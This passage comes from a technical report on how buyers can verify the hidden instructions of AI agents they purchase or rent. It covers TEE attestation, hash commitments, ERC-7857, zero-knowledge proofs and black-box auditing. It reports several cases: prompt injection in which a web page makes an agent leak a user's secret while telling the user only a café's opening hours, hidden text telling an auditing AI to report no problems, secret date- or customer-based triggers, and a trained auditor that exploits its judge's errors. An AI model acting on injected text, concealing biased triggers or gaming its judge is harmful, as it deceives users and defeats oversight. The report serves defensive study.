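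In one simulated attack, someone added a hidden instruction to an agent's system prompt. The check stopped the attack in every trial, which is almost true by definition, since a changed text has a different hash. The results without the check are more informative, because they show that the five models tested refused the tampered prompt in only 27% of trials and followed it in the rest. The system's checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, not counting the time to hash the prompt, which is also very short for a few pages of text.

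Nguyen and Husain ran the whole simulation in one process, without hardware attestation, and the host supplied its own measurements. The check can therefore catch an outsider or a careless colleague who edits the prompt, but not someone who controls the host. A dishonest seller who hosts the purchasing assistant could report the approved hash while sending the model all forty-one lines.

To stop this, the same program must compute the hash and pass the text to the model, and it must run inside a TEE. Omega works roughly this way. The proof-of-guardrail wrapper could do the same if it added a hash of the secret instructions to the data it signs.

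The source of the approved hash also matters. In ATI, the agent's own organisation issues it, so the purchasing assistant's seller could approve the dishonest version. A buyer would want the hash to come from a signed audit verdict instead. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a design that loads a skill only if it has a valid signature, and rejects an older signed version after encountering a newer one. This second check closes the gap that NVIDIA's signatures leave for old releases.

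With all this in place, restoring the line would change the hash, and the buyer would get an error message instead of a biased recommendation. But the hash has to cover everything the audit covered. If the assistant inserts the date or the buyer's name into its instructions, the auditor can approve a template and let a public program fill in the blanks. For a skill, the hash must cover the scripts and any other files, as NVIDIA's signed list does.

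### Letting a report out

An auditor may sometimes need to send out more than a one-word verdict. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the "confine or declare" rule for such cases. Private data stays inside the TEE unless the system first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. A log in a separate TEE must confirm the entry before anything leaves. People can later read the entries about their own data and verify that none is missing.

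In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent did so but told the user only the opening hours. The log recorded the outgoing request, including the secret. An investigating agent then read the saved conversation inside the TEE and reported the cause of the leak to the service provider without including the secret.

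Recording every outgoing request added only 0.44% to the average time over 723 test tasks. The researchers also checked 13,402 requests that had arrived outside the TEE against the log, and every one had a matching entry.

The system was designed to protect users' data, but a private audit could use it to protect a seller's text. The seller could then check a log of every word the auditor had sent out, so it might be more willing to let the auditor report a sentence about "regional capacity" instead of only a pass or fail. A buyer could use the same kind of log to see whether the purchasing assistant had sent its quotes to anyone. The log would not show the biased recommendation, because the system doesn't count a private reply to the user as a disclosure.

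The log also does not limit how much information leaks. A dishonest operator could hide information in innocent-looking wording, and Shiina and colleagues assume that operators will avoid this because it leaves evidence. The alternative is to restrict the output. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a service in which automated systems review customers' private conversations and report only the category and severity of a problem to the company. The service covers customers' content, not sellers' instructions, but a marketplace could review closed configurations in a similar way.

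### What the verdict gives away

Even true-or-false answers leak information if a buyer can ask enough questions. With $K$ questions and four possible answers to each, Rowstron calculates that a session reveals at most

$$K \log_2 4 = 2K \text{ bits}$$

or 80 bits for 40 questions. That is far too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. Ordinary prose is much more predictable. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so 80 bits could in theory be enough to recover one line of instructions. About forty buyers who pooled their sessions could in theory recover most of the purchasing assistant's text. Real attackers would do far worse than this, but a seller should still limit the total number of questions about a text as well as the number per session.

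Longer reports carry a greater risk of leaking private text. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, warn that a model inside a TEE can still reveal its secret inputs through its answers, word for word or in paraphrase. They train the model to resist word-for-word leaks and add a monitor that rewrites answers to prevent paraphrased ones.

As Imamura notes, a published hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. A rival who had obtained the forty honest lines could add a line favouring each supplier in turn, hash each version, and see which one matched the published hash. The seller can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it.

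### Preparing for the examiner

A verdict is only as reliable as the audit program that produces it, so buyers have reason to want the program published. But a seller with a copy could keep rewording the instructions until they passed, as with NVIDIA's scanner. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) keeps the scoring rules secret because grant applicants would otherwise tailor their applications to the model. Schnabl and colleagues likewise protect the auditor's questions. A secret audit is harder to cheat, but the purchasing assistant's buyer can't tell whether the tests included any order above $50,000. An auditor could publish the program and the range of order sizes but keep the individual test orders secret.

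A seller could also repeat the audit until one attempt passes, then publish only that result. Imamura accepts that a verdict doesn't show that "no audit ever failed", and advises buyers to specify which audit they require. But a seller could still repeat the required audit, and could well get a pass eventually if an AI reviewer's answers vary as much as Rowstron's did. The auditing program could discourage this by recording every attempt in a public log before it starts.

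The hidden text can include prompt injection, such as a line telling any AI that reads it to report no problems. Rowstron concedes that the auditor can't avoid reading such lines. The system keeps a signed record of everything the auditor read, as evidence for a later dispute. But the seller holds the key to that record, so a suspicious buyer might need a court order to see it.

### Edits and outside text

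Any edit changes the hash, so even correcting a spelling mistake requires a new audit. Automated audits make this affordable, though an urgent fix might have to wait a day. A new model also requires a new audit if the verdict came from tests. A serious flaw in the TEE does too, because verdicts signed under a faulty version no longer pass verification once the chip maker withdraws its trust in that version. Because physical attacks on TEEs have become cheap, Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the audit, since a seller hosting it could forge a verdict and another host might steal the text.

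Like NVIDIA's signatures, the hash does not cover instructions that arrive while the agent is working. The system could refuse any download that lacks an approved hash of its own, but a purchasing assistant that downloads new import rules every week would then need an audit every week.

The system can't treat suppliers' quotes that way, because the assistant has to read them and no auditor can approve them in advance. An instruction planted in a quote would reach the model even though every hash matched. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, prompt injection failed in 51% of trials with no checks and in 52% with all checks on.

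## Cryptographic proofs about a hidden configuration: ERC-7857 and FlashProve-Next

A private audit inside a TEE depends on the chip's manufacturer and on anyone with access to the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that dependence but take far more computation. The seller runs a long calculation on the secret text to produce the proof, a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. If the seller's statement is false, the chance of producing a file that passes is negligible.

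Cryptographic proofs could help a buyer both during and after the purchase of an encrypted agent. ERC-7857 is a proposed standard for transferring the agent when it is sold. FlashProve-Next covers the period after the sale, when the hidden configuration is answering requests.

### How ERC-7857 transfers an encrypted agent

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and that records, among other things, who owns non-fungible tokens (NFTs). These are unique digital certificates that people have mostly used to trade pictures. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes selling AI agents as NFTs. An agent's private data can include its model, its memory and its "character definitions", which would presumably cover a system prompt. The encrypted data stays off the ledger, which holds only a hash of it, a plain-language description and the owner's address.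 0G, the blockchain project promoting the standard, argues that older kinds of NFT leave the buyer with an incomplete agent.

If the seller of the purchasing assistant sold it this way, the sale would go as follows:

1. The seller encrypts the forty-one lines, stores the ciphertext and creates a token containing its hash.
2. When a buyer agrees to the price, a program called the prover decrypts the text, encrypts it again with a new key and hashes the new ciphertext.
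3. The prover encrypts the new key so that only the buyer can open it.
4. The buyer signs a message containing both hashes, to confirm that the new ciphertext is available in storage.
5. A program on the ledger checks the proof of these steps, records the buyer as the owner and replaces the old hash with the new one.

Wu and colleagues call the evidence from steps 2 to 4 a transfer validity proof. At step 1 the seller can also supply an ownership proof, which shows that they have the data behind the hash, but this is optional because the transfer proof covers the same point later. The standard names a function for checking an ownership proof by itself, but the interface doesn't define it.

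The transfer proof protects the buyer from paying for a file that won't open or doesn't contain the data behind the hash. The buyer learns that the promised ciphertext arrived, but not whether the agent is good or safe. The assistant with the line about large orders would pass every step. The description on the ledger doesn't help either, because the seller writes it and could call the assistant "neutral".

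After a full sale, the buyer has the key and can read the instructions, like a Lovstudio customer who has paid for a licence. The seller can keep a copy, so the token's owner may not be the only one who has the agent.

The transfer proof could be more useful combined with an audit. Each sale produces a new ciphertext and therefore a new hash, which would normally make an earlier audit useless. But the proof shows that the old and new ciphertexts encrypt the same text. An auditor who had read the original text could in principle vouch for every later copy, as long as the chain of proofs was unbroken.

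The prover can run inside a TEE or produce a zero-knowledge proof. A TEE can handle secrets from both the seller and the buyer, but Wu and colleagues warn that with a zero-knowledge proof, the seller runs the prover and so knows the buyer's new key. The seller can then also read anything the buyer adds to the agent before changing the key.

### Use without access

Many sellers would rather rent out an agent than hand over its text. ERC-7857 lets an owner authorise other people to use an agent without giving them its data. The user sends a signed request to a "Sealed Executor", which checks that the user has permission, runs the agent in secret and returns the result.

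This case matters most for a closed configuration because the user never gets a key. Wu and colleagues call the executor crucial but leave it outside the scope of the standard, suggesting that it could be a trusted party, a TEE or a system using fully homomorphic encryption. Those options differ enormously in how much computation they need and in what the user must trust. The standard also doesn't require the executor to prove that it loaded the data behind the hash. If the seller ran the executor, it could answer using entirely different instructions, and the ledger would look the same.

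### Unfinished code and little evidence of use

The sample code published with the standard on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site rejects every zero-knowledge proof. It has a comment reading "TODO: add ZKP verification" and a line that returns "false" where the check should be. Only the TEE route works, and it relies on a separate program to check the hardware's signature.

The sample code has other gaps. Anyone can create a token with any hash, and an owner can replace the hash, without proving anything. The code also keeps an ordinary transfer function that changes the owner without re-encrypting the data or passing on a key, so a buyer who accepted such a transfer could own an agent they couldn't open. An administrator can replace the program that checks the proofs, so buyers have to trust the administrator too. Replacing a hash does leave a public record, so a buyer could see that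 the seller had changed the file the day before the sale. Developers can write stricter versions, and Wu and colleagues recommend ownership proofs for new tokens and updates.

In December 2025 the standard had the status "Review", two stages short of final. 0G's *ERC-7857 Standard* gives developers instructions for using it under the name "Agentic ID". Noda (2026) reports that 0G opened AIverse, a marketplace for such agents, on 4 March 2026. It is unclear how many agents people have bought there. A separate proposal, *ERC-7662*, would store encrypted prompts that only the token's owner can decrypt.

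### Committing to a hidden prompt

FlashProve-Next addresses the gap that ERC-7857 leaves at the Sealed Executor. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a way for a company that runs a model to prove that a particular answer came from a configuration it committed to earlier. The company first publishes a value called the model ID:

$$\text{model ID} = H(z,\, C_W,\, C_{\text{raw}},\, C_{\text{cfg}})$$

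$H$ is a hash function, and $z$ is a random number that stops people from testing guesses about the contents. $C_W$ fixes the model's weights in the form the proofs use, and $C_{\text{raw}}$ fixes them in the form the company's machines use. $C_{\text{cfg}}$ fixes the hidden prompts and the sampling rule, which is the procedure for picking each token from the probabilities the model calculates.

Editing one line of a hidden prompt changes $C_{\text{cfg}}$ and therefore the model ID, so the public can see that something has changed but not what. Song deliberately makes a new prompt indistinguishable from new weights. Each edit currently also requires repeating a setup proof, which took about an hour on a consumer graphics card for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. This would be inconvenient for a marketplace seller who adjusts the wording every day.

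The proof for a single answer works like this:

1. The model answers at close to its normal speed while a small program records intermediate results.
2. Once the answer is complete, the prover commits to the whole record.
3. A hash of that commitment and the answer determines which parts of the calculation to check, so the company can't choose them.
4. The prover shows that each selected part has the right result for its inputs and the committed weights, allowing for rounding. It does so without revealing any of the numbers.

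The proof has to allow for small rounding differences because graphics processors add long lists of numbers in varying order, which slightly changes the totals. Several earlier systems avoided this problem by proving the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. But that version sometimes picks a different token from the model that answered, and then an honest company can't produce a proof.

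Every proof covers the whole hidden prompt, whichever parts of the calculation the prover checks, so using a different prompt should make verification fail every time. Song tried 13 kinds of cheating on a real model, including an altered hidden prompt, skipped layers and compressed weights. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest answer.

### How many random checks are enough

Suppose a share $s$ of the computation is bad and the prover checks $k$ parts at random. Each check misses the bad parts with probability $1-s$, so the chance of catching at least one is

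$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If half of the computation is bad, ten checks catch the problem with probability $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%. Song uses many more because a dishonest company could keep changing a random number in its commitment, getting a different set of checks each time, until every check landed on a good part. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the life of the service. With 105 checks, the chance that any attempt succeeds is about $2^{64}\times 0.5^{105}=2^{-41}$, or one in two trillion. The full version makes 105 checks each on the computation for the input, the computation for the answer and the choice of tokens.

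These figures apply only when at least half of the computation in a category is bad. By default, the system accepts anything below that, so a company could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer.

Song chose this limit of one half with cost-cutting in mind. A company that secretly uses a cheaper model does nearly all of the calculation wrongly. In Song's experiments, the system counted all of the computation as bad when another model was substituted or the weights were compressed to 4 bits. The limit is therefore generous but workable against this kind of cheating.

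The seller of the purchasing assistant has no interest in saving computation. If the seller runs the model, they could delete the line about large orders, publish an honest commitment and tamper with the answer instead. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, and the seller changes three near the beginning so that it names the supplier who pays the commission. The model then continues from the altered text and will probably generate reasons for choosing that supplier. Because only 1% of the tokens were changed, the 105 token checks would miss them all with probability $0.99^{105}$, about 35%, so the seller would need roughly three attempts to get a valid proof.

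Song acknowledges that the system doesn't prevent small changes to the output. In another mode, the buyer supplies a random number after the seller has committed to the answer, which stops the seller from retrying in private. But that mode makes only 51 token checks and would catch the changed name about 40% of the time. In the full version, lowering the limit on the share of changed tokens from a half to a tenth raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times the resources. It would still tolerate 29 changed tokens in a 300-token answer. So the strict check on the prompt doesn't guarantee that the recommendation followed from it.

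### What a proof costs

Song measured the mode with the buyer's random number on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Answering the request | 5.5 s |
| Generating the proof on a workstation graphics processor | 450 s |
| Total, including preparation | 570 s |
| Checking the proof on an ordinary processor | 10.8 s |

The whole process took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The paper's verification time of 10.1 milliseconds is for a small demonstration calculation, not a model's answer. A run with a 4-billion-parameter model needed only 160 seconds of proving because it made far fewer checks.

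To keep costs down, Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers. This would roughly double the computing a service needs. But if the purchasing firm placed ten orders above $50,000 in a year, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them came with a proof. The firm would do better to request a proof for each large order, since a ten-minute wait is acceptable before a $60,000 purchase.

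The models that run serious agents are much larger, but proofs are starting to reach that size. Song reports that the earlier system FlashProve, by Rinberg and colleagues, handled a model with 400 billion parameters. Proving took about 72 times as long as the model needs to read its input. FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model and doesn't cover hidden prompts. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves every layer of the model separately instead of sampling. Wang measured parts of small models and projects that proving would take about 14 minutes for the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

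FlashProve-Next suits a company that runs its own model and adds hidden instructions to it. Anyone checking a proof needs to see the request, so a seller who sends the purchasing assistant's instructions to someone else's model as part of each request would have to reveal them. The seller could avoid this by running an open model, or by asking the model host to include the instructions in the host's commitment.

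### Which parts a computer has checked

Song wrote much of the mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The Lean files contain 696 definitions and theorems. They prove how many checks each limit needs and the bound on repeated attempts, given stated assumptions. They also prove that an honest company's choice of token will pass if its hardware stays within the declared rounding limits.

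The Lean work doesn't yet connect these theorems to the software that builds the proofs, so a programming error could still let a false proof through. It also assumes that one of the main cryptographic components is secure. The largest gap is that nobody has fully proved that the faster version of the system, which produced the figures above, keeps a seller's prompt secret. Song's written argument that the system reveals nothing about the prompt is complete only for the older version.

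### Other ways to prove where an answer came from

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to prove that an answer came from a declared agent. In the paper's system, VET, each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each one. The document also contains hashes of the procedures that build the agent's requests and read the replies. A hash of the document serves as the agent's name.

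The comparison below uses their estimates from December 2025.

| Method | Time compared with no proof | Who or what the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TEE that relays messages to an outside model | About the same | The TEE, its maker and the model company |
| Model running inside a TEE | 1 to 1.3 times | The TEE and its maker |
| Notarised web connection | 2 to 5 times | The notary and the model company |
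| Many computers repeating the calculation | One full run per computer | An honest majority |
| Cryptographic proof | 100 to 10,000 times | The mathematics |

At the time, Grigor and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs practical only for models about the size of GPT-2. Song's result is for a model several times larger than the smallest GPT-2, with resource use at the bottom of the range Grigor and colleagues estimated.

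They prefer the notarised connection, which they call a Web Proof, for agents that use commercial models. The notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the seller and the model company but can't read the messages. Afterwards it signs a commitment to the conversation, and the seller can reveal some parts and keep others hidden. The model company doesn't have to change anything. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct request took 1.8 seconds and a first notarised request took 2.5. By the 32nd message, a notarised request took 6.6 seconds because every request resends the whole conversation.

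For the purchasing assistant, this method has an advantage over FlashProve-Next because the notary's signature covers the model company's exact reply. Changing three tokens to swap the supplier's name would invalidate the proof. But the hidden part of the request could contain any instructions, so the seller would also need a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden part matches a published commitment. That proof would cover only a few pages of text instead of a whole model, so it should take much less computation than Song's.

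Grigor and colleagues note that their system doesn't stop a dishonest host from choosing which answers to reveal, as with proof-of-guardrail, or from reusing an old proof.

### The same prompt or an acceptable one

Even if the problem of small changes were solved and every answer came with a perfect proof that the committed configuration produced it, the proof would not rule out dishonest instructions. If the seller of the purchasing assistant committed to all forty-one lines, including the dishonest one, the proof for a biased recommendation on a $60,000 order would be valid, because the bias comes from the committed instructions. The proof would fail if the seller removed that line without publishing a new commitment.

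ERC-7857, FlashProve-Next and VET all prove that a configuration is the same, which is different from proving that it is acceptable. Song explicitly excludes proof of acceptability for weights, noting that such a system cannot detect a model with a backdoor, and the same reasoning applies to a prompt.

Proof of identity is still useful. Like Omega's measurements, it can show that today's answer came from the same configuration an auditor reviewed. Customers with the same model ID can also compare experiences, knowing they are using the same assistant. If a dispute reaches court, the seller can't present the forty honest lines as the full text, because only the original text matches the commitment.

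### What a seller could prove about the text

A zero-knowledge proof can in principle go further than identity and establish a property of the hidden text. If $c$ is the published commitment, the seller proves this statement:

$$\text{there exist } t \text{ and } z \text{ such that } H(t,z)=c \text{ and } P(t)=1$$

The text $t$ and the random number $z$ stay secret. $P$ is a public program that returns 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property can be anything that a program of reasonable size can calculate from the text.

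For example, a seller could easily prove that the instructions are under 4,000 characters, but instructions that short can still contain a dishonest line.

Proving that the prompt contains none of a list of forbidden strings would be more useful. A program can check this by reading the text one character at a time and tracking whether it is partway through any forbidden string. Song already uses a similar program to prove that structured answers follow a required format. FlashProve-Next doesn't apply such checks to the prompt, but its proofs already cover the whole prompt, so adding one looks feasible.

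If the buyer's list contained every supplier's name, the seller of the purchasing assistant could not produce the proof while the original line remained in the instructions. But the seller could evade the check by misspelling the name, replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one, or referring to "the supplier founded in 1962". A buyer who could choose any list could also abuse the system by guessing at honest instructions one phrase at a time.

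Proofs about changes might be the most practical. A seller could prove that a new version differs from the audited one only in a date or a single corrected word, which would avoid a new audit for every small edit. The property is exact, so a seller can't get around it with clever wording. The rule would have to specify which words may change, though, because a one-word edit can turn "never" into "always".

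A seller could also prove the output of a fixed classifier, a model that reads the instructions and scores them for signs of bias. If the classifier were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, Wang's projection suggests that a proof would take minutes, and the seller would need only one for each version of the instructions. But the buyer wouldn't learn whether the score was right, and the classifier might well give a good score to a biased instruction that used a phrase like "proven regional capacity".

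An ordinary zero-knowledge proof has one prover who knows all the inputs, which is a weakness here. The seller runs the classifier, so the seller must have a copy and can practise against it, whereas a private audit in a TEE can keep its tests secret. The single prover is also why the seller ends up with the buyer's key in ERC-7857.

### Why "acts in the buyer's interest" is different

A buyer would most like a proof that the assistant acts in the buyer's interest. Expressing that as a statement of the kind above would require a program $P$ that reads the instructions and returns 1 only if they serve the buyer.

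No such program can work from the text alone. For example, an instruction to prefer suppliers with proven regional capacity is sensible for a firm with five capable suppliers nearby, but for a firm with only one, it means every large order goes to that supplier. The text is the same in both cases, so $P$ must return the same result, which will be wrong for one of the firms.

The program could take a description of the buyer as a second input. But then the firm would have to write down how much it values price against delivery time, reliability and its relationships with suppliers, for situations it may not have thought about. Most firms have never done this. If two managers disagree about whether saving $3,000 was worth a late delivery, it isn't clear what the formal statement should be.

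Even with a complete description, the promise would cover every order the assistant might ever receive, but a proof like Song's covers only one answer at a time. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{5000}$ possible requests of 1,000 tokens, far too many to run. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program behaves correctly on every input without trying each one, but only when "correctly" is exactly defined and the program is simple enough to reason about. Large language models are currently too complex for this.

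A seller could avoid the problem of definition by using a powerful model to assess the instructions. $P$ would then return 1 if the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the instructions serve the buyer. With enough computing, someone could prove this formal statement, but the proof would establish only what that model outputs. In Rowstron's private audits, some of the auditing model's judgements changed even though nothing relevant had changed. Fixing the model's random choices would make its answer repeatable, but no more likely to be right.

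A narrower promise, such as "The recommended supplier has the lowest total cost, including delivery", does have an exact definition. But the purchasing firm already has the quotes and the recommendation, so it can check that promise with a spreadsheet and doesn't need a proof about the hidden instructions.

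## Testing a hidden configuration from outside: custom GPTs and tool-using agents

A firm that can check one of an agent's recommendations with a spreadsheet can check a hundred the same way. This black-box testing requires only the access that any customer has, with no key, special hardware or help from the seller. But a tester sees a limited number of answers and has to generalize from them to all the others.

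### Automated checks of custom GPTs

Custom GPTs were well suited to outside testing because OpenAI's GPT Store offered hundreds of thousands of them and showed users their descriptions but not their instructions. Those instructions were often poorly protected. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 90% of the system prompts were easy to obtain. The test results are becoming historical because OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. The retirement date is December 11 (Digital Matters, *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11*, 2026).

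In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 custom GPTs against OpenAI's rules on romantic companions, academic dishonesty and other people's privacy. They found candidates by searching the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking". GPT-4o read each custom GPT's public description and wrote five direct requests inviting that GPT to break the relevant rule. A program typed the requests into the ChatGPT website, and GPT-4o judged each response against a more detailed version of the rule. A custom GPT failed if any of its five responses broke the rule.

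In total, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. The number of chats a GPT had hosted was almost unrelated to whether it passed. The evaluation cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per GPT, while five minutes of a human reviewer's time would cost about $1.25.

The automated judge agreed with a human on 39 of 40 sample responses, but with so few samples its true error rate could still be above 10%. The researchers had also prepared deceptive requests, which wrapped the forbidden task in a story or a role-play. They left these out of the main study, partly because three human annotators agreed little better than chance on which of the resulting responses broke the rules.

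*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covered far more of the store but relied mainly on what builders advertised. Of the 755,297 GPTs collected between March and October 2024, it identified 2,051 (about 0.3%) whose names, descriptions or suggested questions openly broke OpenAI's rules. Rodriguez and colleagues found a much higher rate because they searched for likely offenders and judged GPTs by what they would do when asked.

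The GPTRACKER team also looked for builders who hid their intentions. They found 50 malicious web domains in 446 GPTs. Some of these GPTs posed as legitimate services, such as new trading platforms, and had passed OpenAI's review. A scanner can look up a phishing site's address, but it has nothing similar to look up for the purchasing assistant's bias.

OpenAI did not always remove GPTs that researchers reported for violations. Within two weeks, it took down 1,316 of the first 1,804 GPTs that the GPTRACKER team reported. When Rodriguez and colleagues sent in their results, OpenAI directed them to a form that they would have had to fill in separately for each GPT. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone.

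### Is it the instructions or the model?

A bad answer from a custom GPT doesn't show whether the builder's instructions or OpenAI's model is at fault. Rodriguez and colleagues also sent 688 of their request sets to plain GPT-4, with no builder's instructions, and the verdict was the same for 93% of them. Of the 382 custom GPTs in this group that had failed, only 34 failed on requests that plain GPT-4 handled properly. Another 14 custom GPTs passed where plain GPT-4 failed. Some of these differences are probably random.

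The 58.7% therefore reflects the behavior of GPT-4 and GPT-4o much more than dishonesty by builders. But comparison with the plain models gives buyers a simple way to isolate what the hidden text adds. Several romantic GPTs, for example, posted links to outside chatbot services, which the plain models never did. To use this method on the purchasing assistant, a buyer would need to know which model it runs on and have access to that model.

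A violation also doesn't prove that the instructions permit it, because an honest seller's agent can fail a test in spite of its instructions. In tests described in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke the applicable policy in 286 of 300 risky cases, and still broke it in 122 after the policy was added to the prompt.

Researchers have begun to test for faults more like the purchasing assistant's. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies chatbots whose operators give them a hidden goal that reaches customers "through fluent advice". An auditor has to classify these chatbots from the outside, and the study built a dataset of 15 models from five families for this task.

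### PROBE: training a model to do the testing

Five fixed requests may be enough for a chatbot, but an agent that books flights or places orders can break a rule halfway through a long conversation. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, train a small language model to hold such conversations and look for broken rules. They set this up as a game between the auditor and a target agent that doesn't change:

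1. The auditor receives a customer's situation, such as a route, a date and a budget, and writes a message as that customer.
2. The target replies, and may call tools that search flights or change bookings.
3. The auditor reads the reply and writes the next message. It never sees the tool calls or the target's instructions.
4. Checking programs called verifiers inspect everything, including the tool calls, and work out the auditor's reward.
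5. Training makes messages that earned a high reward more likely.

The main part of the reward for each turn is

$$r_{\text{viol}} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \sigma_i \, v_i \, d(n_i)$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the target has broken rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma_i$ is the rule's severity, from 0.5 to 4. The factor $d(n_i)$ is 1 the first time the rule is broken in a conversation, 0.5 the second time and 0 after that. Without it, an auditor could earn a high score by provoking one easy violation over and over. Smaller rewards encourage the auditor to reach new tools, look for rarely broken rules and sound like a real customer.

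The test environment, SkyAssist, is a simulated airline booking service with 643 flights, eight tools and 20 rules. For example, the target must quote prices only in US dollars and get explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor had 4 billion parameters and the target had 30 billion. Each auditor held 50 conversations, and Mishra and colleagues counted how many of the 20 rules each auditor caught the target breaking at least once.

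| Auditor | Rules caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 1 |
| Untrained 30-billion-parameter model | 7 |
| The same model with examples to follow | 9 |
| Best trained 4-billion-parameter auditors | 11 |
| Fixed script written with knowledge of what triggers each violation | 11 |
| 30-billion-parameter model playing a cooperative customer | 12 |

Training helped, since a small trained model found more than an untrained one several times its size. The last two rows show simpler methods that did at least as well. A simple script matched the trained auditors once its writer knew what would trigger each violation, but the buyer of a closed configuration doesn't know that. A simulated customer who just tried to complete a booking caught violations of one more rule than the trained auditors did, because it got further into the process.

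The main limit was how far the conversations got into a task. In one trained auditor's 50 conversations, the target searched for flights 461 times but made only three bookings and no cancellations, so rules about bookings went mostly untested. A tester who never gets the purchasing assistant as far as a large order would have the same problem.

### Automated judges and unfamiliar agents

The table gives corrected scores. Mishra and colleagues originally used a language model to judge four of the rules, and the best auditors scored 12 under that judge. But two people who labelled 208 of the judge's decisions agreed with only 39.6% of them. One auditor learned to exploit the judge's errors during training. The apparent violations it found of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but the stricter check that replaced the judge confirmed none of them.

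*Offscript* (2025) had mixed results with an automated auditor that checked whether a chatbot followed its users' custom instructions. At least one of two experts saw a violation in 48.1% of the conversations it flagged. In some of the others, the auditor had provoked the violation. A buyer should therefore read a sample of the flagged conversations before accusing a seller. Automated judging worked far better for Rodriguez and colleagues, perhaps because a finished essay or a declaration of love is easier to recognise than a broken custom instruction.

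Mishra and colleagues also tested a trained auditor on agents that were not used in its training. Against a target built on Google's Gemma model, it caught 8 of the 20 SkyAssist rules, while the fixed script again caught one. On τ-bench, another set of simulated customer-service tasks, training raised the number of rules caught only from 2 to 3 out of 10, although violations found in 50 conversations rose from 13 to 29. The training carries over to some extent, but a buyer couldn't assume that an auditor trained on airline bookings would do well on purchasing.

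PROBE also needs two things that the buyer of a closed configuration may lack: a list of rules, each with a program to check it, and a record of the tool calls. In one conversation, the auditor asked for a flight without naming the departure airport. The target asked for the missing airport, but it had also sent the search tool an incomplete request, which was against the rules. The reply did not reveal the violation. Mishra and colleagues therefore present PROBE as a tool for the company that operates an agent.

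### How many tests are enough

Suppose an agent misbehaves on a share $p$ of requests. As with FlashProve-Next's random checks, the chance that $n$ independent tests all miss the problem is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives, for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who finds no violations in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%. The exact formula is better for very small samples. It shows that a custom GPT that passed all five of its tests could still, at the same confidence level, break the rule being tested on up to 45% of similar requests.

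The same formula shows how likely a tester is to meet a hidden trigger.

| Share of requests that set off the trigger | Chance that 300 tests include one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |

Message limits are a bigger obstacle than computing power. At the price Rodriguez and colleagues paid for writing requests and judging responses, 300,000 tests would cost under $800, plus whatever the seller charges for the answers. But the ChatGPT website limited a paying user to 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, 3,000 tests take about a week and 300,000 take about two years.

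If a judge is wrong 2.5% of the time, 3,000 tests produce about 75 false alarms. A trigger that fires once in 1,000 requests would add about three real violations, and someone would have to find them among the false alarms.

### Triggers that random tests never meet

These calculations assume that the test requests resemble the ones the agent will receive in use. The rule of three doesn't apply to kinds of requests that the tester never sends, so a cautious buyer who tries the purchasing assistant on 300 small orders learns nothing about large ones. In this case the remedy is simple, because order size is an obvious thing to vary. A tester could spread 300 orders evenly over several price ranges and would set off the $50,000 trigger many times.

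A trigger tied to one customer is much harder to find. If the seller's hidden instruction is to favour the supplier only when the buyer is a particular pump manufacturer, an independent laboratory could run a million tests under its own name without setting it off. Other customers would truthfully report good results. The pump manufacturer could find the trigger, but only by testing under its real name.

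If a date triggers a hidden behavior, tests run before that date won't reveal it. Buyers who run the agent on their own computers can get around this by setting the clock forward, but they usually can't when the seller hosts the agent. The seller has a reason to choose a date trigger, since new customers are most likely to run tests in the first few weeks.

### Why one bad recommendation proves little

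Even a test that sets off the trigger produces only a recommendation for a more expensive supplier, with reasons. Honest assistants make that mistake too. Suppose that one seller in 300 is dishonest, which was the rate of malicious skills in ESET's scan. Suppose also that an honest assistant recommends the wrong supplier on 5% of large orders, and a dishonest one does so every time. After one bad recommendation, the chance that the seller is dishonest is

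$$\frac{1 \times 1}{1 \times 1 + 299 \times 0.05} \approx 6\%$$

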